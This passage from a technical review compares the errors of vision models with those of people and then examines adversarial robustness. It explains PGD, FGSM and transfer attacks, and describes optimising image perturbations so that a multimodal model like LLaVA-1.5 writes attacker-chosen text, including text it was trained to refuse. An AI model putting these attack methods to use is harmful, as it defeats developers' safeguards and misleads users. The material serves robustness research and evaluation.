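Accuracy doesn't fully explain how closely a model's errors match people's. A large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet had nearly the same average accuracy as CLIP, 70.6% against 70.8%, but its error consistency with people was lower, at 0.222 against 0.281. Something about how CLIP learned seems to have made its errors more like people's, though the experiments on captions, labels and architecture described earlier did not isolate a single cause.

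Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts, cues that happen to predict the label in the training pictures. To check this, they compared pairs of models. On sketches, two models with different architectures, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, trained on the same pictures, had an error consistency of 0.74. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and one on repainted ones, had an error consistency of 0.44. The difference was much larger on edge drawings (0.68 against 0.10) and small on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). This fits the idea that the training pictures shape a model's errors more than its architecture does, and it suggests why a new and much broader training set could change those errors.

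### Data and parameters

Among the six BiT networks, which are ResNets of different sizes trained on the same 14 million images, the larger ones did not make more human-like errors. Error consistency with people was 0.240 for the smallest network and 0.233 for the largest, and the four in between ranged from 0.204 to 0.252 with no trend by size.

More training data had a mixed effect on error consistency. A ResNet-50 scored 0.208 when trained on 1.3 million images, 0.240 on 14 million and 0.211 on 940 million. For the two vision transformers that the team tested with both 1.3 million and 14 million training images, the larger dataset raised accuracy but lowered error consistency, from 0.222 to 0.206 for the larger model and from 0.223 to 0.209 for the smaller.

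Across all 52 models, Geirhos and colleagues still found that training on more than standard ImageNet was linked to higher error consistency with people (p < 0.0001). Using a transformer also helped a little, but all the factors together explained only about half of the variation between models.

Google's ViT-22B later took the top places on the same 17 sets. The version fine-tuned on 560-pixel images had the highest error consistency, while the 224-pixel version was the most accurate. As with its shape bias, the lead could come from its training data or its number of parameters.

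### How precise the scores are

Many of the differences in the last few paragraphs are only one or two hundredths. Klein and colleagues asked how meaningful such differences are when each condition contains only 160 to 640 pictures. They used bootstrapping, in which they drew pictures at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score, thousands of times over. The spread of the results shows how much a score might have changed with a slightly different set of pictures.

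For a single pair of observers and 400 pictures, the range that contains 95% of the results is about 0.2 wide, as large as the gap between models and people. Averaging over many conditions and people narrows it. When the team repeated the complete 2021 calculation in this way, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with any model, but each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On average, about one pair of models in seventeen swapped order (the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped was 0.88).

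Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, uses the same human data. A CLIP model was again the best there, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

These results don't overturn the main finding of 2021, but they make much of the detail unreliable. The 0.11 gap between CLIP and Noisy Student is large compared with the differences between neighbouring models, while the larger transformer's drop of 0.016 with more data could easily be noise. The differences among the six BiT networks could also be noise, which could mask a small effect of size. For future experiments, Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%.

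### New distortions

*LAION-C*, the 2025 alternative to ImageNet-C for models trained on web data, applies six new distortions to ImageNet validation pictures, each at five strengths. One replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour. The other five redraw the picture in bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches from other photographs, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers and could look at each picture for 2.5 seconds, over twelve times as long as in 2021.

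The most accurate of 58 vision models was a large vision transformer from the EVA family, which averaged 67.5%. The best person reached 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%) scored between the two, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. People did about as well as the models on the tiled and shifted pictures, but on the checkerboard the best person scored 63.4% and the EVA model 97.2%.

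Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the text of *LAION-C*, but from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. *LAION-C* notes that this matches the range found for older models and concludes that better performance now indicates "super-human (in other words, less human-like)" vision. Its explanation is that some models can still name an object when patches hide between about two thirds and more than 90% of it, probably by using the background that remains visible.

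The results support a weaker claim, that the models have become more accurate but not noticeably more human-like. Three features of the experiment make even this claim uncertain.

No two people saw the same picture, so there is no figure for how well people agree with each other on these distortions. An error consistency of 0.4 between a model and people would be poor if people reached 0.8 with each other, and excellent if they reached 0.45.

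The limit also matters for the checkerboard pictures, where the average person was 53.1% accurate. Compared with a person of that accuracy, the EVA model, at 97.2%, could not score above 0.06 even if the person also missed every picture it missed. A low score on these pictures follows from the model's accuracy and cannot show that it uses a different strategy.

The third difficulty works in the opposite direction. The paper's description suggests that it calculated each model's score over all the people's answers together, whereas the 2021 study calculated scores separately for each level of distortion. Suppose two observers both get 95% of the mildly distorted pictures right and 10% of the heavily distorted ones, with unrelated errors within each half. Over the whole set they agree on 86% of the pictures, compared with 50% expected by chance, so their error consistency is 0.72. That consistency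 arises entirely because both do worse on heavily distorted pictures. Scores from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly, and the match between their ranges is weak evidence that nothing has changed since 2021.

### Describing scenes

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared people with nine vision-language models on a broader task than naming one of 16 objects. The models, released between 2017 and 2025, ranged from an early captioning network to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and they described 200 pictures. Half the pictures came from a standard collection of everyday scenes, and half were film frames that show complicated social behaviour, such as a boy who laughs and yelps while a nurse vaccinates him. Twenty people described each picture, and another group voted for the best description, which served as the standard.

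On the film frames, the four older models did much worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer models came close to the top-ranked ones. The newer models had also nearly eliminated errors such as missing or misnaming an important object, or inventing one.

Models still differed from people in one way, as they sometimes depended on different parts of the picture. The researchers covered a third of each picture with a black mask, in three different positions, and measured how much each mask changed the description. This is the study's closest test of whether models see as people do, but it is crude because each comparison rests on a correlation across only three masks.

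The study does not use error consistency, and it mainly finds that errors have become rarer. Two choices could also make the newer models look better than they are. The similarity score comes from language models made by OpenAI and Google, the companies that made all five of the newer models, and the researchers checked it against human ratings using descriptions from three of the older models. They also classified the older models' errors by inspecting the output of the object detector, but classified the newer models' errors by asking follow-up questions, which might prompt a model to notice what it had missed. The nine models differ in architecture, training data and size, so the study tracks a decade of progress rather than the effect of scale alone.

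### Silhouettes, five years later

Silhouettes were one of the five sets on which more accurate models made more human-like errors in 2021. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 80 of the original silhouettes. They used the original answers from ten people, who averaged 71.9% accuracy, with an error consistency of 0.489 between people.

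By 2026, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Only four reached the human level of error consistency: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The other 30 that beat people on accuracy typically reached 78% of the human figure. The rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was only 0.38, compared with an almost perfect relationship in 2021.

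The limit on the score is not the main reason. SigLIP, a network trained on images and text much like CLIP, was 83.8% accurate. At that accuracy it could have scored up to about 0.66 against a single person of average accuracy, but it scored 0.365. An older CLIP model scored higher, at 0.453, although it was less accurate, at 75.0%.

Athreya and Malladi conclude that human-like grouping of shapes comes from how developers train a model rather than from accuracy or scale. Their own results still allow for some effect of scale. Companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models, but they usually sell several versions of the same generation, and the cheaper ones are presumably smaller. The parameter counts of two open families are known.

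| Family, smallest version to largest | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM: 256 million, 2 billion | 43.0, 72.2 | 0.248, 0.303 |
| Qwen2-VL: 2 billion, 7 billion | 77.0, 82.3 | 0.333, 0.391 |
| GPT-5: Nano, Mini, full | 69.6, 78.7, 78.5 | 0.292, 0.395, 0.470 |
| Gemini 2.5: Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 81.8, 83.5, 83.8 | 0.324, 0.344, 0.372 |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 75.0, 68.8, 82.5 | 0.427, 0.441, 0.431 |

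Error consistency rose with each step in size in four of the five families and stayed flat in the Claude family. Error consistency rose even in Gemini 2.5, where all three versions were already well above human accuracy. It showed no consistent trend across generations. For Claude Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8, it was 0.431, 0.589, 0.329 and 0.389, with little change in accuracy.

Eighty pictures are far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. Scoring each model against ten people reduces the noise, but the ranges are still wide, and a few silhouettes could account for much of the jump between two versions of Claude. Error consistency between two people also varied widely, from 0.150 to 0.812, so a model at 0.4 may agree with one person better than another person does.

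Errors thus become more human-like with scale most clearly when training data grows, on pictures where people are still more accurate than the models. The evidence for the number of parameters is weaker, since there was no visible effect among the BiT networks of 2021 and only a modest one within the model families of 2026. Once a model is more accurate than people, the relationship weakens or disappears. For a model that is far more accurate, it has to reverse, because a model that makes almost no errors cannot share many with people.

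## Attacks on large undefended models

The laboratory comparisons with people used the same distorted pictures for every model. An attacker instead starts from one model and searches for a change that makes it fail. To find out whether scale helps against such an attacker, researchers test undefended models, which their developers have not trained or modified to resist adversarial perturbations. Most of the large models discussed so far are undefended.

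### How an attacker searches

Developers train a classifier by using the gradient of the loss to adjust its parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the picture so that the loss rises. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, the attacker's gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if the corresponding value increased.

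The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, write one step of it as

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, $x_t$ the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $J$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. In words:

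1. Run the model on the current picture and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each colour value up or down by $\alpha$ accordingly.
4. If a value has moved further than ε from its original, put it back at the limit.
5. Repeat from the new picture.

Suppose a red value starts at 120, with a budget of four levels and a step of one level. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 121, 122, 123 and 124. The next step would take it to 125, so clipping returns it to 124. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the value moves back to 123. The attacker uses only the gradient's signs because an L-infinity budget lets every entry change by the full amount regardless of the others. When the loss is close to linear, the attack does the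 most harm by moving each entry as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss.

An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear across the perturbation budget, but the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradient. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but can attack a substitute model and hope that the resulting image also fools the target, which researchers call a transfer attack. The attacker can also query the target many times and watch how its answers change.

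Adversarial perturbations computed on one network can fail badly against another. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, with a budget of one grey level. Perturbations computed from its own gradients cut its accuracy from 86.4% to 19.7%, but with perturbations computed on a ResNet it still scored 85.8%. The transformer looks safe in the second test only because the perturbations were made for a different network. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested attacks between many pairs of models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* and found that perturbations transfer better between networks of similar architecture.

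### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Robust accuracy depends on the most harmful change within the budget, and an attack finds only some change within it. Let $a(x)$ be the perturbation that some attack produces for the picture $x$. Since $a(x)$ is one of the allowed changes, it can't do more damage than the worst of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x+a(x)),y)\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{worst}}(f)$$

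A model's accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy. A result of 0% is conclusive, because the attack has found a failure for every picture, but a result of 40% may mean either that 40% of the pictures are safe or that the attack stopped too early.

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, and it kept 44.5% accuracy under FGSM, 38.7% under PGD with 100 steps, and 34.1% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients, and it has no settings for the researcher to tune.

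Some networks also have gradients that give an attacker little guidance, so even a long white-box search gets stuck. Shao and colleagues describe transfer attacks as a check for this problem. If adversarial images made on another model fool the network more often than those found with its own gradients, the white-box search has failed and the measured accuracy is too high.

A weak attack can also give the wrong ranking of models by robustness. In tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, the largest ResNet trained on 12.8 million images kept 47.2% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 41.6% for a vision transformer trained on the same images. Under eight steps of PGD, the ResNet's accuracy fell to 13.9% and the transformer's to 24.7%.

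### One family of networks, measured in every way

In 2019 Facebook released four image classifiers trained on about a billion Instagram pictures with noisy labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) compares them with a network trained only on ImageNet. All five are ResNeXt-101 networks, which are related to ResNet. The narrowest Instagram network has the same architecture as the ImageNet one, so any difference between those two comes from training. The other three are two, four and six times as wide, and the widest has about 829 million parameters.

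The study is unusually useful because it tests the same networks for corruption robustness, shape bias and resistance to attacks. It measures corruption robustness by mean corruption error, which is a network's error on each ImageNet-C distortion divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the distortions. A score of 66.6 means roughly two thirds as many errors as AlexNet. The last row of the table shows an adversarially trained ResNet-152 for comparison.

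| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Corruption error | Shape bias (%) | Black-box attack (%) | White-box, 10 steps (%) | White-box, 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, width 8 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 25.9 | 69.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instagram, width 8 | 82.2 | 51.7 | 39.1 | 78.3 | 34.4 | 0.1 |
| Instagram, width 16 | 84.2 | 48.8 | 42.7 | 80.7 | 40.7 | 0.3 |
| Instagram, width 32 | 85.1 | 47.0 | 40.6 | 82.0 | 30.6 | 0.1 |
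| Instagram, width 48 | 85.4 | 45.7 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 65.3 | – | – | – | 55.7 | 47.9 |

The Instagram networks are clearly better on the average-case measures. From the first network to the widest, corruption error fell by 21 points and shape bias rose by 17. Changing the training data at constant width accounted for about 70% of the fall in corruption error and nearly 80% of the rise in shape bias.

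The training data and the network width also seem to have had different effects. Switching to Instagram pictures at the same width cut ordinary ImageNet errors by 14% and the corruption score by 22%. Increasing the width from 8 to 48 then cut ordinary errors by a further 18% but the corruption score by only 12%. This resembles the pattern for natural shifts, where different training data moved models off the usual line and increasing network size mostly moved them along it.

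Orhan used his own measure of the attack budget, ε, which is the largest change to any pixel value divided by the largest value in the clean picture. In most photographs the brightest value is near the maximum, so ε = 0.06 allows each value to move by about 15 of the 255 levels, nearly four times the usual 4/255.

Under a ten-step white-box attack at this budget, the ImageNet network's accuracy fell to zero, while the Instagram networks kept between 29.7% and 40.7%. They had not been trained to resist attacks, yet they did better than one earlier method designed to do so, which reached 27.9%. Orhan took the ten-step result as consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' argument that weakness to random distortion and weakness to attack have the same origin. With fifty steps, however, none of these networks exceeded 0.3%. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 lost only about eight points when the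 attack went from ten steps to fifty.

The step size helps to explain why ten steps were too few. Each step moved a pixel value by 2/225, so a value needed about seven steps to reach the edge of the budget, which left only about three for correcting the direction. The Instagram networks' failures existed all along, but the attack took longer to find them. Extra training data raised the compute needed for the attack from roughly ten gradient computations per picture to at most fifty, which is negligible compared with the training run. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also reports a relation between the attacker's compute and success in language models, where size alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

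The black-box results make the networks look even more robust. Orhan computed these perturbations on a smaller ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-50, whose own accuracy fell below 10% at 0.01, the smallest budget he tried. At 0.06, they lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-101 by about nine points and that of the widest Instagram network by less than three. The smaller drop is weak evidence that training on a billion images nearly solved the problem, because the ResNeXt-50 learned from the same data as the ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-101 and probably shared more weaknesses with it than with the Instagram networks.

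He also ran a check that doesn't depend on error rates. Starting from an ordinary picture, he adjusted the pixels to excite a single unit near the end of the network as strongly as possible. Earlier work had shown that in adversarially trained networks this produces recognisable shapes, which differ from unit to unit. In both the ImageNet network and the widest Instagram network, the pictures looked almost unchanged, so tiny pixel adjustments could still alter the internal features arbitrarily.

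The fifty-step result is strong evidence that this family gained no robustness at that budget. It is much weaker evidence about smaller budgets, because Orhan ran the fifty-step attack only at 0.06.

### Is the flat result a floor effect?

A perturbation of 15 levels out of 255 may be too strong for any undefended network to resist. If every network scores zero, the test has a floor effect and can't distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones.

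To see what the test could hide, let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify the picture $x$, with $r(x)=0$ if the model is wrong to begin with. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of pictures for which $r(x)$ is larger than ε:

$$\mathrm{acc}(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(x) > \varepsilon\big)$$

Suppose that $r(x)$ is a quarter of a level on every picture for a small model, and a whole level for a model a hundred times larger. The larger model withstands perturbations four times as big, but at a budget of four levels both models have zero robust accuracy, so a graph of robust accuracy against size is flat. To find out whether scale affects robustness, a researcher has to use smaller budgets or measure $r(x)$ itself.

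Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran their eight-step tests on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with a budget of one grey level, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The table gives each network's accuracy, in per cent, when attacked with its own gradients. The networks were pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | 1.3m pictures | 12.8m pictures | 300m pictures |
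|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 16.0 | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 19.7 |

Accuracy under attack was above zero and varied with model size. Among the ResNets, it generally rose with the number of parameters, whatever the training data. Among transformers trained on 300 million images, the larger ones did much better than the smaller ones.

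More data had a less consistent effect. Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to these attacks, and this was true overall for the ResNets. But the two smaller transformers became less robust, with ViT-B/16's score falling from 14.3% to 5.4% as its training set grew more than 200-fold. Each score is based on 1,000 pictures and has a margin of error of two or three points, so that drop is too large to be noise.

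The gains under attack are also small compared with those on random distortions. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-101x1 with the least data scored 50.2% and ResNet-152x4 with the most data scored 73.4%, which reduced errors by nearly half. Under attack, they scored 2.0% and 17.9%, which reduced errors by about a sixth.

Even these modest gains may be overstated. Each of the eight steps moved a value by an eighth of a level, so a value could reach the one-level limit only by moving in the same direction every time. With one reversal, it could end up at most three quarters of a level from its original. The comparison with one-step attacks suggests that a stronger search might shrink the gains further. Among the ResNets trained on 300 million images, the smallest kept 30.6% accuracy under FGSM and the largest 52.7%, so scale seemed to add 22 points. Eight steps of PGD reduced the difference to about 10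 points. These figures don't show how large it would be after fifty or a hundred steps, and the Instagram networks are a reason for caution.

Liu and colleagues measured $r(x)$ more directly. For each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded, lowering the budget when the attack worked and raising it when it failed. Plotting the share of pictures that survive at each budget gives a curve for each model instead of a single score. They did this with AutoAttack for 55 models of many architectures, with about 8 million to 290 million parameters.

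One group had earlier reported that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and another that they offer no advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different attack budgets the two groups chose, which shows why robustness needs to be measured as a curve over attack budgets.

For undefended models, the curves within each architecture lay very close together, and size had little correlation with robustness. The team attributes this to undefended models all being so poorly protected that their curves have little room to differ. This is a milder floor effect, in which every undefended model fails at small budgets and any gap between large and small models is slight compared with the budgets researchers usually care about.

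Plain vision transformers resisted larger perturbations than the other architectures did. The best undefended model was the largest plain vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images. The same pretraining made Swin transformers less robust. Several of the models with the highest ordinary accuracy lost it fastest as the perturbation budget grew.

Pretraining had a far clearer effect on unattacked images. It raised the average accuracy of ViT-L, the largest transformer, from 35.4% to 57.4% over ten test sets covering ordinary images, natural shifts and corruptions.

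Shao and colleagues reached similar conclusions using AutoAttack with small perturbations. Pretraining on larger sets of ordinary images did not significantly improve adversarial robustness. Among transformers that include convolution-like processing, a larger version kept 20.8% accuracy, while one with ten fewer transformer blocks kept 12.9%. But among plain transformers, the smaller ViT-S/16 was more robust than ViT-B/16. They attribute the larger convolution-like model's advantage to its higher proportion of transformer blocks rather than its size.

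The evidence mostly supports the claim that adversarial robustness stays flat as undefended models grow. At budgets of several levels, these models score at or near zero whatever their size, so a test there couldn't detect a small improvement. At one level, some large models keep more accuracy than small ones, though the gain is uneven and depends partly on the attack being short. Scale may slightly increase the smallest change that makes a model fail on a picture, but that change is still too small for people to see.

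Size matters much more once a model has some robustness. In the same benchmark, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) with 48 million parameters kept 54.3% accuracy at 4/255, and one with 189 million kept 60.1%.

### Undefended image networks inside language models

Developers build multimodal language models with existing image networks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) studies LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP image network to a language model with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about a picture one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

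The attacker can use the same search as before with a different loss. If $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the correct answer, $p$ the question and $P_\theta$ the probability that the model assigns, then the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, p\big)$$

An attacker can search for a perturbation that makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible, or for one that makes the model as likely as possible to write a sentence the attacker has chosen. A multimodal model under attack can describe things that aren't there or produce text that its developers trained it to refuse, whereas a classifier can only name the wrong class.

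Undefended models scored close to zero on captioning and question answering under attack. The language model gave little protection. Malik and colleagues found that the perturbation does its damage mainly by corrupting the image network's output, which the language model then takes as input. CLIP does well on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, but the systems built on it failed under perturbations of a few intensity levels per pixel.

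Applying strong random transformations to each picture before the model processes it raised performance from near zero to the level of models with adversarially trained image networks. The attacker had the model's parameters but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could apply similar ones during the search, so the result is evidence of protection only against an uninformed attacker.

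LLaVA-1.5 is a small model from 2023, and these results don't measure the largest multimodal systems of 2026. Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on a system with private parameters. They have to rely on query and transfer attacks, and for the reasons above, a low success rate with those methods would not show that the system is robust.

### A study that found robustness rising with scale

One recent study seems to contradict all this. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They report the attack success rate, the share of pictures a model classified correctly before a change and misclassified after it. A tenfold increase in training data went with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with one 13.4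 points lower. If $n$ is the number of training images and $m$ the number of parameters, their separate fits are

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.5 - 3.16\log_{10} n \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR} = 141.2 - 13.39\log_{10} m$$

The second formula implies a large effect across the range of models tested. It predicts 42% for a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and 20% for the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters and actually scored 10.3%.

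What matters is how the team chose the changes. Six categories make up the average:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, with fixed patterns and opacities
- manipulations that use objects from another image collection
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C
- the renditions of ImageNet-R

None of these involves a search against the model under test. The study calls them black-box attacks because they need no access to the model's parameters, but a black-box attacker usually uses a substitute model or the target's answers to choose a harmful change for each picture. A random change of hue, or a circle drawn over every picture at the same opacity, does not depend on the model. The study therefore estimates the average-case risk defined at the start, for six distributions of changes, two of which are standard benchmarks of average-case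 robustness. Its findings agree with the surveys of natural shifts and corruptions, but they do not answer the question about worst-case robustness.

The study comes closest to choosing a worst case in its comparison with people, which used the mask configuration that had fooled some of the models most often. Six people each classified 25 pictures at each of four opacities and stayed above 93% accuracy throughout. At the highest opacity, even the best models missed about 13% of the pictures that people identified. The same mask covered every picture, so an attacker who chose a separate mask for each picture and model could do more damage.

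Zimmerli and colleagues describe their focus on black-box attacks as a limitation and leave it to future work to test whether the trends hold under gradient-based attacks. Readers could still take the title and the abstract's phrase "adversarial resilience" to mean that scaling up protects against adversarial perturbations in the stricter sense. All the evidence from white-box attacks on undefended models points to a much smaller effect of scale.

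The study's estimate of the effect of dataset size is also fragile. Dataset size and model size had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When the team fitted both at once, the effect of tenfold more data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of tenfold more parameters stayed at 12.5. In the joint fit, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the attack success rate by only 2 points, compared with 13 when dataset size is fitted separately.

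The study separated the two factors with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated variables with uncorrelated combinations of them. If it kept both combinations, this gives the same answer as an ordinary regression on the original variables, which can't isolate the effect of data because the models also differ in other ways. Some learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone, and their image sizes vary. The result seems at odds with the controlled experiments, in which the kind of training image mattered most, but the number of images doesn't reflect what they show. DINOv2's developers curated its 142 million training images, and its largest version slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

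### Training against attacks can make random changes worse

Adversarial training directly improves worst-case robustness, so researchers can use it to test whether average-case robustness improves too.

Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison of 52 models with people included a series of ResNet-50s adversarially trained at increasing strengths. The more strongly trained networks had a higher shape bias and performed worse on randomly distorted images.

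Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a wider range of test sets, using networks they adversarially trained at 4/255. The table compares two architectures with and without this training. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except on ImageNet-C, where they are 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better throughout. Stylized-ImageNet contains repainted ImageNet pictures.

| Test set | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ConvNeXt-L, standard | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial |
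|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 66.1 | 84.3 | 78.1 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 | 9.1 | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 2.6 | 41.3 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 23.3 | 15.3 | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 | 21.8 | 40.1 | 45.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 25.2 |

Adversarial training mostly helped on images that change an object's style but keep its outline, such as paintings and sketches. It hurt on ObjectNet's odd viewpoints and on corruptions. On ImageNet-A, the large ConvNeXt lost two thirds of its accuracy. The ResNet-50 gained accuracy there, but this means little because the makers of that set chose images that a standard ResNet-50 got wrong. Adversarial training generally lowered accuracy, but plain vision transformers were an exception. ViT-B averaged 39.1% over the ten test sets with adversarial training and 35.8%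 without it, compared with 51.9% when pretrained on 14 million images.

One possible reason is that the networks differ in how much fine detail they use. Liu and colleagues filtered out the finest detail in each picture and gradually restored it until the network named the object correctly. Adversarially trained networks generally needed less detail than standard ones. Since adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine patterns, a network that ignores them is harder to attack. But it also loses information that helps with unusual objects and unfamiliar views, which would fit the losses in the table.

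Shape bias can therefore rise with different kinds of robustness. In the Instagram networks, it rose with robustness to corruptions, but fifty-step white-box attacks still succeeded almost every time. In adversarially trained networks, it rose with robustness to attacks, while robustness to corruptions usually fell. Part of the increase in adversarially trained networks may come from how the cue-conflict score works, since Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of adversarial training on their alternative test. Either way, a higher shape bias in a large model is not evidence that it would withstand an attack.

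## Mathematical accounts of the gap between random and chosen perturbations

Larger undefended models handle noise and fog much better than smaller ones, yet an attacker can still fool them with a tiny, carefully chosen change. Several groups have tried to explain this with geometry. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, and in a space that large a random change usually has to be far larger than a chosen one to do the same damage. A model can therefore become much more robust to random changes while the smallest harmful change hardly grows. The calculation is short for a linear classifier, the simplest kind.

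### A linear classifier in noise and under attack

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each colour value in a picture by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total. The pictures whose total is zero form its decision boundary, which is flat. If a correctly classified picture is at distance $r$ from the boundary, an attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation of L2 norm $r$ by moving the picture along $u$, the unit vector that points straight at the boundary.

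Now add noise instead. Let $\eta$ be a list of $d$ independent random values, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of $\eta$ that lies along $u$ brings the picture closer to the boundary. This part, $u\cdot\eta$, is a weighted sum of independent normal values, and because the squared entries of $u$ add up to one, it is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise causes an error when this part exceeds $r$, so

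$$P(\text{error}) = P(u\cdot\eta > r) = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The number of dimensions has no effect on this probability, but it does affect the length of the noise. The $d$ squared entries of $\eta$ average $\sigma^2$, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. With $\sigma = 0.1$ on the scale from 0 to 1, a typical colour value moves by tens of levels out of 255, which people see as heavy grain. The noise has a length of about 38.8. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is at a distance of $r = 0.1 \times 2.33$, or 0.23, so the noise is about 170 times as long as the perturbation an attacker needs. The table gives the distance for other error rates. The last column shows how far an L-infinity attacker would have to move each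 colour value if all the weights had the same size.

| Errors in noise ($\sigma=0.1$) | Distance to the boundary | Change per colour value (levels of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Cutting the classifier's error rate in noise ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the boundary. A perturbation that moves every colour value by the usual budget of 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, nearly thirteen times the largest distance in the table. For a classifier with equal weights to withstand it, the error rate in noise would have to be less than 10^-800. No test on random noise could distinguish such a classifier from one that fails once in a trillion times.

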